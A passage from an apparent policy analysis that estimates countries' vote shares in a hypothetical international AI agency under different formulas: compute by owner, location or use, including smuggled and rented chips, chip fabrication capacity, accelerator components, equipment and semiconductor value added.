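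The gap between the American share of compute by owner (80%) and by location (72%) is too small, because the location figure includes the first half of 2026, when the American share was rising. Weighting the same yearly shares only up to the end of 2025 puts about 68% of the world's compute in the United States. American companies would then have owned compute in other countries equal to about 12% of the world's total, or about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. This is more than Chinese companies owned anywhere, including smuggled chips. The two figures come from separate datasets, so the true gap could be several points larger or smaller.

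### Adding the smuggled chips

A count by owner should include smuggled chips, because they belong to owners in China. Epoch AI's researchers estimated the flow in two ways, first from chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and then from sales in China. For the first estimate, they collected allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and news investigations, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of it. The median was 530,000. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and got about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 660,000.

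Nobody knows the detection rate, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Two cases, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and one involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged total. If the allegations in either case were mostly wrong, the first estimate would be much lower. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate was lower, at 452,000, but its range overlaps heavily with Epoch AI's.

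To turn these numbers into vote shares, add the smuggled chips to China's legal stock and divide by the world total:

China's share = (legal and domestic compute + smuggled compute) ÷ world compute

The smuggled chips do not increase the world total, because their makers had already sold them to someone else. Two of Epoch AI's own comparisons supply the missing numbers. The alleged 300,000 would be a quarter of China's legal and domestic compute, which makes that stock about 1.2 million. The median of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's compute, which makes the world total about 22 million. (The Decoder reported just over 15 million in January 2026, most likely because sales data for late 2025 were still missing.)

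| Smuggled compute through 2025 | All compute owned by Chinese companies | China's share by owner | China's share by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| 290,000 (low) | 1.5 million | 6.8% | 8.9% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 8.5% | 11.1% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 2.8 million | 12.7% | 16.7% |

*Compute in H100-equivalents. Sourced: the three smuggling estimates. Calculated: all other figures, from a legal and domestic stock of 1.2 million and a world total of 22 million. Assumed: for the last column, that Chinese companies rent 24% of their compute abroad, a published estimate for the end of 2026 applied here to the stock of 2025.*

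The percentages would change little with a different world total. If the total were 17.1 million and China legally held 5% of it, China's shares by owner would be about 7%, 9% and 14% in the three smuggling cases. But its legal stock would then be only 855,000, and smuggled compute would make up 44% of its total under the median estimate. Epoch AI puts the smuggled share at roughly a third, which fits the larger totals in the table.

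China's share is 8.5% when compute is counted by owner and 10% when it is counted by location. For chips inside China, the two counts should be nearly equal unless foreign companies own a lot of compute there. The gap more likely reflects errors and different dates than a real difference.

An agency would have trouble applying this correction. China would gain about three percentage points of the votes if its companies declared their smuggled chips, and according to Epoch AI, selling such chips inside China is legal. But a declaration with serial numbers would help American investigators trace the suppliers, so Chinese companies might well give up the extra votes to protect their supply of chips.

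### Estimated vote shares by owner

Giving the United States 80% and China 8.5% leaves 11.5% for all other countries, compared with 18% when computing power is counted by location. Searches found no published breakdown of this 11.5%, so the table divides it roughly in proportion to each country's share by location, but gives Malaysia less and Singapore more.

Malaysia gets a smaller share because foreign companies run much of its computing power, while Singapore gets a larger one because it is home to cloud companies with chips in other countries. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 processors at the sites of one such company, Megaspeed, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. If their average power matched that of the chips missing from those sites, they would equal about 190,000 H100s, or 0.9% of the world total. Attributing them to Singapore is uncertain because Megaspeed's chief executive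 is under scrutiny for close ties to China. If an agency decided that Chinese owners controlled the company, Singapore could lose most of its votes.

| Country or group | By location | By owner | Range by owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 80% | 74–84% |
| China | 10% | 8.5% | 7–13% |
| Taiwan | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2–1.5% |
| South Korea | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2–2% |
| Japan | 1.5% | 1% | 0.5–2.5% |
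| Netherlands | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1–1% |
| Rest of the EU | 3.5% | 2% | 1–4% |
| United Kingdom | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2–1.5% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 1% | 0.3–3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1–1% |
| Malaysia | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.1–1.5% |
| Singapore | 1% | 1% | 0.3–2% |
| India | 1.5% | 1% | 0.3–2% |
| All others | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1–5% |

*Every country is a member. By location: compute acquired since 2022, including the first half of 2026. By owner: end of 2025. Sourced: the American and Chinese shares by location, and the American 80%. Calculated: China's share by owner and its range, and the lower end of the American range. Assumed: the upper end of the American range and all figures in the other twelve rows. The ranges cannot all reach their upper or lower ends at once.*

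### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Ownership can be a poor guide to who benefits from a chip. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. These arrangements don't affect national votes, because the owners and users are all American. Renting does affect votes when a company rents from a foreign owner or in a foreign country.

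Chinese companies rent the best Nvidia chips on a large scale in Southeast Asia because US export controls stop them from buying those chips for use at home. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, finds that Chinese firms dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing power.

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access to foreign data centres would supply about 24% of China's total compute by the end of the year. iG, a Brazilian news site, reports that three quarters of those data centres are in Southeast Asia, and that the institute expected the share to reach 31% by the end of 2027. Chips that China owns would supply the other 76% in 2026, so dividing China's 8.5% by 0.76 gives about 11% with rented chips included.

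ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the institute's totals, which are more recent than Epoch AI's ownership data. By those totals, China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 1 million of them remotely. If the world's stock grew 2.6× a year from 22 million, it would be about 47 million in October and 57 million in December. China's share would then be between 8% and 10% by use, and between 6% and 7.5% by ownership. Both shares are below those for 2025, as expected when most new chips go to the United States.

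ChinaTalk's own model put remote access at roughly a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, down from more than a third in its April estimate. With the same median stock, a fifth gives China 10.6% of the votes and a third gives 12.7%. The revision therefore lowers China's share by about two percentage points, which is more than the total share of most countries in the table.

Estimates of how much compute China rents differ less than estimates of what share of its compute is rented. ChinaTalk puts the rented total at the equivalent of 1.12 million Nvidia H200s, close to the institute's 1 million. The two disagree mainly about how much compute China has at home.

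### The host states that lose votes

Malaysia would lose the most under a count by use. If three quarters of 1 million rented H100-equivalents are in Southeast Asia, they make up between 1.3% and 1.6% of the world's compute in late 2026, and Malaysia's central estimate by location is 1.5%. Most of this compute appears to be in the Malaysian state of Johor. By ChinaTalk's count, three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the capacity at the foreign sites that Epoch AI tracks and that likely have Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. The Johor and Batam sites together added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

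Malaysia might keep some votes if its true share by location is closer to 4%, the top of its range. Indonesia, which falls under "all others", would lose less.

Counting computing power by owner would also take votes from host countries elsewhere in East and Southeast Asia. McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* estimates that, outside mainland China, Western cloud providers account for 70% of the region's demand from very large cloud companies, and Chinese companies for the other 30%. If they own their chips in the same proportions, Japan, Malaysia, Indonesia and their neighbours would get no votes for this capacity, even though they supply the land and electricity.

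The United States could also lose votes if computing power were counted by use, because European and Asian companies rent a lot of it from American clouds. Nobody has published a figure for this, so the tables contain no American share by use. An agency would also have to define who counts as the user. When a French office worker asks an American chatbot a question, the user could be the French employer, the American developer or the cloud company that runs the machines. The estimates for China treat the company that rents the chips as the user.

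Rentals can also end abruptly. In October 2026 the Chinese company Tencent signed a five-year, $7 billion contract with Oracle for computing power equivalent to 100,000 modern chips, but Oracle cancelled it a few weeks later. If each chip equalled 2.5 H100s, the contract covered about 0.5% of the world's compute. Under a formula based on contracts, China's vote share would have risen by half a percentage point when the contract was signed and fallen by the same amount when it was cancelled.

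### The American licence rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has faced the same question. It published an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips on 19 November 2026, according to its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. The rule combines location, ownership and use.

Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for buyers with an American parent company if the exporter reports the shipments. Two identical servers going to the same town in Johor can therefore face different rules if only one of the buyers has an American parent.

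The part about use applies worldwide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The licence requirement can also apply to chips already installed if their use changes later.

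Any formula based on compute has a political problem, because the United States could change other members' votes by granting or refusing export licences for chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without a decision. Those chips would have been about 2% of the world's compute in late 2026. Approval would have given that 2% to the three host states if compute were counted by location, and to China if it were counted by owner or by use.

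The rule also shows how hard it would be to define use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule never defines "remote access". The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or videos. DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. An agency would have to decide whether a chip that ranks TikTok videos counts as AI capacity. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule does not yet cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned that restricting only foreign data centres would push Chinese companies towards data centres inside the United States. If votes were counted by use, such a move would take votes from the United States instead of Malaysia.

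Governments lack the information to count even the owners of computing power. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Users are even harder to identify, because cloud providers rarely reveal their customers and some Chinese companies rent through intermediaries.

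Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. That would improve the count by location and perhaps the count by owner. To count computing power by user, the government would also need the data centres' customer lists and would have to trace who owns each customer.

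## Votes by chip fabrication

Chip production can be measured in several ways, each of which would put a different country first. If votes were based on total capacity to process silicon wafers, China would lead with about 32%. Taiwan would lead with about 85% if only leading-edge logic chips counted, and South Korea with about 53% if votes were based on spending on the main components of AI accelerators. The United States hosts 72% of the world's AI compute but would get less than 10% of the votes under all three formulas.

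### All wafers

The industry measures a factory's capacity in wafers (discs of silicon) per month. Wafers come in several sizes, and a 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, which uses a database of 1,433 factories, therefore converts their capacities to 8-inch equivalents.

I-Connect007's *Global Semiconductor Fab Capacity Projected to Expand 6% in 2024* gives 2025 capacity forecasts by SEMI, the chip manufacturing industry's association: 5.8 million wafers a month for Taiwan, 5.4 million for South Korea, 4.7 million for Japan, 3.2 million for the Americas, 2.7 million for Europe and the Middle East and 1.8 million for Southeast Asia. These figures are almost certainly in 8-inch equivalents too, because the OECD's total for Japan in that unit is just over 5 million.

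China's capacity can be estimated from the figures for other regions. The OECD finds that China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States had 87% of the world's capacity in September 2025. SEMI's figures for Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia add up to 4.5 million wafers. If these regions account for the remaining 13%, the world total is about 34.6 million. Subtracting the other regions leaves about 11 million for China, or 32%. Because the 87% is rounded, China's share could be anywhere from 29% to 34%. The OECD warns that its data probably understate Chinese capacity, because factories there disclose little and report late. In its *World Fab Forecast* (2026), SEMI expects China to stay in first place in 2026 and 2027.

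Most of this capacity has little to do with AI. Chinese factories that can make power chips, which control electric current in things like cars and chargers, can process 6.28 million wafers a month, compared with 0.39 million for those that can make advanced logic. These categories overlap because the OECD counts a factory's full capacity under every type of chip it can make. This formula would give as many votes for a wafer of power chips as for a wafer of AI accelerators of the same size.

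South Korea would want the agency to count only 12-inch wafers, which its large memory factories use. An older SEMI forecast for 2025, reported in I-Connect007's *Global 300mm Semiconductor Fab Capacity Projected to Reach New High In 2025*, gives South Korea 24% of 12-inch capacity, compared with 15.5% of all capacity. Taiwan would prefer to count only foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. The market research firm TrendForce estimates that Taiwan had 46% of foundry capacity in 2023, China 26% and South Korea 12%, according to Semiconductor Digest.

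Even "foundry capacity" has no standard definition. The consultancy Yole Group puts China's share at 21% and South Korea's at 19% for 2024, according to SemiWiki. South Korea couldn't have built enough in one year to raise its share by seven points, so the two firms must be counting different factories.

### Leading-edge logic and the cut-off

Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. A formula based on leading-edge fabrication needs a cut-off on this scale. The cut-off determines how many votes China gets and whether Taiwan alone has a majority.

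| Country | Below 20 nm, all makers | 16/14 nm and below, foundries only | 3–5 nm, all makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 45% | 66% | 85% |
| United States | 24% | 10% | 8% |
| South Korea | at most 11% | 11% | 5% |
| China | 11% | 9% | 1% |
| All others | at least 8% | 4% | 1% |

*By factory site. Sourced: the four named countries in the middle column (TrendForce, 2024). Calculated: the first column, from OECD capacity data for September 2025, and "all others" in the middle column. Assumed: the last column, starting from Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's share in 2025.*

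According to the OECD figures used for the first column, Taiwan can make 1.55 million wafers a month, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million, in 8-inch equivalents. The OECD counts 48 advanced logic factories with an average capacity of 72,000 wafers a month, so the world total is about 3.46 million. South Korea ranks below China, so its share of that total can be no more than 11%.

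The middle column comes from TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024). The American share is much smaller in this column, most likely because Intel's factories mainly make Intel's own processors and so aren't counted as foundries.

Only the 3–5 nm column fits the strict meaning of leading-edge fabrication, since current accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use these processes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below, with a range of 85% to 95%. Nearly all of TSMC's share is in Taiwan; the exception is its first factory in Arizona, which had just entered mass production in March 2025.

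The table assumes that this factory runs at half the average size for advanced logic, or about 16,000 12-inch wafers a month. That is 5% of the 319,000 that Epoch AI's figures imply for the world in 2025. The other 10% of world capacity belongs mainly to Samsung and Intel, and its division between countries is a guess. Taiwan's share could range from 75%, with a full-size Arizona factory and the low estimate for TSMC, to 95%, so it exceeds two thirds in every case.

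China's 1% is the most disputable figure in the table. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February 2026 report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that China made fewer than 20,000 wafers at the 7 nm or possibly 5 nm level and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. If these are monthly figures, as is usual for capacity, and an agency accepted all of the wafers as leading-edge, China would have up to 6%. Output of 100,000 would give it 24% if nobody else expanded. But a 7 nm cut-off would also include TSMC's 7 nm factories, so China would gain less than these figures suggest.

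Negotiators could argue about the labels as well. The OECD notes that process names below 14/16 nm no longer describe a straightforward shrinking of transistors and partly reflect marketing. A rule based on the "5 nm" label would let a chipmaker gain votes for its government by renaming a process. A measured quantity, such as transistors per square millimetre, would be harder to manipulate.

### The components of AI accelerators

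Most leading-edge chips are not for AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only 10% to 12% of the world's 3–5 nm wafers in 2025, and that Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than those four combined. A leading-edge formula would therefore give Taiwan most of its votes for making processors for phones, PCs and other products.

An AI agency could choose to count only the components that go into accelerators. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents data on logic wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2025, the four American designers used roughly 90% of the world's supply of HBM and roughly 90% of the supply of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process.

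Epoch AI estimates the supply of each component differently:

- For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by the price of a wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 each, that makes about 400,000 wafers, and dividing by TSMC's 90% share gives 445,000 for the world. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts TSMC's own output that quarter at 385,000, so the method seems fairly accurate.
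- TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates, which rise from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later.
- HBM is measured in dollars. Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share. Micron, for instance, earned nearly $2 billion from HBM in its fiscal fourth quarter of 2025 and had about 21% of the market, which implies a world market of about $9.5 billion.

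Epoch AI works out what the designers used by multiplying the number of chips they produced by the amount of each component in a chip, with an allowance for defects, and then converts the result into dollars. In 2025 the four designers spent $7.0 billion on logic, $8.3 billion on packaging and $31.5 billion on HBM. They spent another $5.3 billion on circuit boards, power delivery and other parts, which the calculation below leaves out because their origin is unclear.

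Turning this spending into votes requires each supplier's share of HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 57%, Samsung 22% and Micron 21% in the fourth quarter of 2025. The two Korean companies' combined share stayed at 79% from the second quarter of 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, even though SK Hynix lost share to Samsung.

Korea's votes are then 79% of $31.5 billion, or $24.9 billion, divided by the $46.8 billion spent on all three components. That is 53%.

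| Country | Logic | Packaging | HBM | Share by value | Share if each component counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0 | 0 | $24.9 billion | 53% | 26% |
| Taiwan | $6.6 billion | $8.3 billion | $3.3 billion | 39% | 68% |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | $3.3 billion | 7% | 4% |
| United States | $0.4 billion | 0 | 0 | 1% | 2% |

*By factory site, 2025. Sourced: total spending on each component and the suppliers' shares of HBM. Assumed: all Korean HBM comes from Korea, Micron makes half of its HBM in Taiwan and half in Japan, all packaging takes place in Taiwan, and Arizona makes the same proportion of accelerator logic as of TSMC's other 3–5 nm wafers. Calculated: everything else.*

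Weighting by value takes 29 percentage points from Taiwan and gives 27 of them to South Korea. The argument for it is that memory stacks, logic wafers and packaging steps have no obvious common unit other than money. But high spending on memory doesn't prove that South Korea has more power over AI. Equal weights come closer to measuring who could stop production, because an accelerator needs memory, logic and packaging. A designer unhappy with SK Hynix can turn to two other memory suppliers, while TSMC has almost no competition in packaging.

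Votes by value would also rise and fall with prices. If HBM became 50% more expensive and nothing else changed, South Korea's share would rise from 53% to 60%. Price changes of that size do happen. According to Counterpoint Research, the market for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, grew by 385% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Factories can't expand nearly that fast, so most of the growth must have come from higher prices.

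The estimates of component costs are uncertain too. Memory made up 63% of the four designers' component spending in the last quarter of 2025, but Epoch AI allows for 54% to 73% if the errors in its cost estimates all push the share in the same direction. If other parts make up a tenth of the total cost, South Korea would have between 47% and 64% of the votes, which is probably but not certainly a majority.

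China's share is zero in this calculation because the dataset doesn't cover Huawei, Cambricon or other Chinese designers, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Its true share is above zero but probably no more than a few percent, because Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's. The Chinese memory maker CXMT already has 10% of the DRAM market, but Counterpoint Research doesn't list it among HBM suppliers.

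### Factory site or factory owner

So far, each factory has counted for the country where it stands. An agency could instead count each factory for its owner's home country. TSMC's factories in Arizona and Japan would then count for Taiwan, Samsung's in Texas for South Korea, and Micron's factories in Japan, Taiwan and Singapore for the United States.

| Country | Leading-edge logic, by site | Leading-edge logic, by owner | Accelerator components, by site | Accelerator components, by owner |
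|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 85% | 90% | 39% | 33% |
| South Korea | 5% | 5% | 53% | 53% |
| United States | 8% | 4% | 1% | 14% |
| Japan | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Rest of the EU | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| China | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

*Sourced: TSMC's 90% of leading-edge logic, which is Epoch AI's assumption. Calculated: accelerator components, from the spending table and its assumptions. Assumed: all other figures for leading-edge logic. Components are weighted by value.*

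The United States would lose half of its small share of leading-edge logic under the owner rule, because TSMC owns the Arizona factory. Under the same rule, it would gain 13 points in the component formula from Micron alone. American negotiators would therefore want different rules for different formulas, and the formula would have to be chosen first.

Nobody has published shares by owner for wafers of all kinds. If votes were counted by owner, Japan would lose some to the United States, because the American company Micron is one of the five companies with the most capacity in Japan. China would lose some as well. According to SemiWiki, much of the Chinese foundry capacity that exceeds domestic demand either belongs to foreign companies or is open to outside customers. CRN Asia's *China could overtake Taiwan as world's biggest chip manufacturer by 2030* reports Yole Group's view that ownership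 will matter more to the foundry market than location.

The case for the site rule is stronger for factories than for data centres. A company can ship its chips to another country in a few weeks, but a chip factory takes years to build and is nearly impossible to move. In a crisis, the host government could seize the factory, though it might not be able to run it for long without the owner's engineers and process knowledge. An agency that wanted to measure the ability to build more leading-edge factories should credit the owner.

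### American factories by 2030

American shares by site are likely to rise, but forecasts have changed quickly. TrendForce's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (2025) forecast that the United States would have 22% of advanced capacity by 2030 and Taiwan 58%. Nine months later, SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) reported new TrendForce figures of 28% and 55%. In May 2024 TrendForce had expected Taiwan to fall to 55% as early as 2027, three years sooner than in the new forecast.

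The OECD's list of planned factories implies a smaller American gain. In capacity below 20 nm, the United States would add 0.62 million wafers a month, Taiwan 0.47 million, and the next four countries 0.52 million together. If companies built all of this and nothing else, the American share would rise from 24% to 29% and Taiwan's would fall from 45% to 40%. Companies may not start building some of these factories for five years or more, and could still cancel them.

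By 2028, most of the American increase at 3–5 nm and below would have to come from Arizona. TrendForce expects TSMC's second and third factories there to start mass production between 2026 and 2028, and three more after 2030. If the first three each reach the average size for advanced logic (32,000 12-inch wafers a month) and Intel's output stays the same, the United States would have about 26% of the votes with no expansion elsewhere, and about 19% if other countries expanded by half. Some expansion elsewhere is almost certain, since SEMI (2025) forecast 69% growth in the world's advanced capacity through 2028. TSMC's Arizona factories would not earn the United States any votes under the owner rule.

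The American share of all wafers will probably stay below 20%. Converge Digest reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, expects announced projects to triple the country's capacity by 2032. Even if American capacity tripled from its 2025 level while world capacity grew by 5% to 6% a year, the American share would rise from 9% now to about 19% in 2032.

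Under the component formula, memory affects vote shares more than anything TSMC builds. Moving all of Micron's HBM production to the United States would add about 14 points to the US share at 2025 prices, while moving a quarter of TSMC's accelerator logic would add less than four. Micron leads the companies expanding in the United States, where planned memory factories would add 1.71 million wafers a month, compared with 2.36 million in South Korea. These totals include ordinary memory as well as HBM.

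### States with chips but no factories

The UAE and Saudi Arabia would get almost no votes under any of these formulas, because they import the chips for their data centres. SEMI forecasts that spending on factory equipment in "Europe and the Mideast" will grow by 191% in 2026, but that region includes Ireland, Germany and Israel, so the figure is weak evidence of growth in the Gulf.

The Netherlands would also do badly, because wafers made with ASML's lithography machines count toward the countries where the machines run. Malaysia's chip industry mainly assembles and tests chips, work which the OECD's figures exclude because they cover only factories that process wafers. India has almost no capacity yet, but its planned factories are the largest addition outside the main producing countries.

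| Country or group | All wafers | Leading-edge logic | Accelerator components |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9% | 8% | 1% |
| China | 32% | 1% | 0% (not covered) |
| Taiwan | 17% | 85% | 39% |
| South Korea | 15.5% | 5% | 53% |
| Japan | 13.5% | 0% | 7% |
| Netherlands | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Rest of the EU | 5.5% | 1% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0% | 0% | 0% |
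| Saudi Arabia | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Malaysia | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Singapore | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| India | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All others | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |

*By factory site, 2025, with every country as a member. All wafers: monthly capacity in 8-inch equivalents. Leading-edge logic: 3–5 nm wafers. Accelerator components: logic, packaging and HBM for four American designers, weighted by value. Calculated: the first five rows for all wafers, from SEMI and OECD figures and with the Americas treated as the United States, and all figures for accelerator components, with the assumptions given above. Assumed: the other rows for all wafers, which divide SEMI's regional totals, and the whole leading-edge column, which starts from Epoch AI's 90% for TSMC. Zero means less than 0.5%.*

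## Votes by equipment, materials and chip design

The Netherlands gets 0.5% of the votes or less under every formula so far, although the world's most advanced chip factories depend on Dutch machines. Japan does well only when all wafers count, because its older factories then earn it 13.5%. Both countries are strongest in supplying other people's factories, so they gain votes only if the agency counts factories' inputs as well as their output. If votes follow the value that companies add at each stage of the supply chain, the Netherlands gets about 3%, Japan 12% and the United States 38%. If votes follow how hard each country is to replace, the three could each get about 21%.

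### Who makes the machines and materials

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. Chemicals then wash away part of the photoresist, and other machines etch or add material where the wafer is bare. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for the best older machines.

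ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines (Tung 2026, *Taiwan at the Core*). Four Japanese companies (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm) have a near-monopoly on EUV photoresist and roughly three quarters of the market for all high-end photoresists. The largest makers of blank silicon wafers are Japan's Shin-Etsu and Sumco and Taiwan's GlobalWafers.

Outside lithography, American companies lead in most kinds of chip-making equipment. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned 44% of the ten largest suppliers' revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Those shares affect the vote only if the formula credits the country that makes the machines. SEMI also publishes equipment sales by region, but it counts each sale in the region where the machine ends up.

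| Country | By maker's home country | By place of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 9% (North America) |
| Netherlands | 28% | under 3% (all of Europe) |
| Japan | 24% | 6% |
| China | 4% | 30% |
| South Korea | 0% | 24% |
| Taiwan | 0% | 24% |
| All others | 0% | 4% |

*Sourced: the first column, the ten largest suppliers in the third quarter of 2025 (TrendForce, in Tung). Calculated: the second column, from SEMI's sales for the first quarter of 2026 (also in Tung).*

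The number of companies on the list can change the countries' ranking. Tung gives another table, of the twenty largest suppliers in 2024, but its printed total of 20.8% for Japan is wrong. The ten Japanese companies in the table add up to 26.9%, which puts Japan just ahead of the Netherlands at 25.7%. If the agency counted only the ten largest suppliers in the table, the Netherlands would lead by 29% to 22%, because six of the Japanese companies would be excluded.

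The American lead is larger in chip design. American companies sold $425 billion of chips in 2025, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* by LaRocca (2026), research director at the Semiconductor Industry Association. Those sales were 53.4% of the world total, the highest American share since 1984.

A formula based on chip sales would therefore give the United States a majority by itself. Other countries would object that the United States was getting votes for work done in Taiwan and South Korea, since the price of an Nvidia chip includes what Nvidia pays TSMC to make it and SK Hynix for the memory.

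### Votes by value added

Measuring value added solves this problem because it counts each company's work only once. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Global share of value added for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) defines value added as the value of what an industry produces minus what it spends on energy, materials and purchased services. For example, a company that buys $100 of inputs and sells the finished chip for $300 adds $200.

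*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* splits the chip industry's value added in 2022 by stage and region (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024, for the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group).

| Stage | Weight | US | China | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | EU | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software and licensed designs | 3% | 68% | <1% | 3% | <1% | <1% | 25% | 3% |
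| Design of logic chips | 30% | 65% | 5% | 11% | 3% | 4% | 9% | 4% |
| Design of memory chips | 9% | 25% | 3% | 4% | 60% | 7% | <1% | <1% |
| Design of other chips | 17% | 41% | 9% | 5% | 4% | 18% | 17% | 6% |
| Equipment | 12% | 47% | 3% | <1% | 3% | 26% | 18% | 2% |
| Materials | 5% | 9% | 18% | 28% | 18% | 12% | 6% | 10% |
| Wafer fabrication | 19% | 10% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 17% | 8% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 6% | 3% | 30% | 28% | 9% | 6% | 3% | 20% |
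| **Whole chain** | **100%** | **38%** | **11%** | **11%** | **12%** | **12%** | **11%** | **5%** |

*All figures sourced (Varadarajan and colleagues). The stage weights add up to 101% because of rounding.*

A country's vote share is its share of each stage multiplied by the weight of that stage, added up over all stages. Japan has 26% of equipment, which has a weight of 12%, so equipment gives it 3.1 percentage points. It gets about as much from each of two other stages, wafer fabrication and the design of "other chips", such as sensors and power chips. These three stages account for more than three quarters of its votes.

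About half of the American 38% comes from designing logic chips, which contributes 65% × 30%, or 19.5 points. China might argue that an agency should count only physical production. If the formula dropped all four design stages and kept equipment, materials, fabrication and packaging, the United States would have 19%, China 18% and Japan 17%.

The breakdown is four years old, but the American total seems to have barely changed. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Devices Industry 2026* puts it at 37%.

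The table has no column for the Netherlands, so its share must be estimated from the EU's. The EU's 18% of equipment gives it 2.2 points, most of which must come from the Dutch company ASML. Using the Dutch share of 2024 equipment sales instead would give the Netherlands 3.1 points. The Dutch chipmaker NXP adds to the country's share through chip design. A reasonable central estimate is about 3%, with a range of 2% to 4%.

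That is a small share of the votes for a monopoly, and the formula could never give a large one. All equipment makers together account for 12% of the industry's value added, so even if ASML took over the whole equipment market, the Netherlands would get only about 12% of the votes from it.

Spending on an input is a poor measure of how much the chip industry depends on it. Deloitte predicts spending of at least $30 billion in 2026 on critical technologies such as EUV machines and tools for packaging HBM, compared with about $300 billion for the AI chips they make possible. The quarterly revenue in SEMI's *Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.7 Billion in Revenue in Q1 2026* (2026) covers design software, licensed designs and related services. At that rate, the yearly total is about $23 billion, or 3% of worldwide chip sales in 2025, yet modern chips can't be designed without the software.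 Equipment sales were $135 billion in 2025 (SEMI, 2026), and SEMI puts materials at $73 billion. Together, these equal about a quarter of chip sales.

The value-added figures also have some problems of their own:

- Varadarajan and colleagues credit design, equipment and materials to the company's home country, but fabrication and packaging to the factory's location. A Micron memory chip made in Japan therefore counts for the United States as design and for Japan as fabrication. That may be a sensible compromise, but an agency would have to choose it on purpose.
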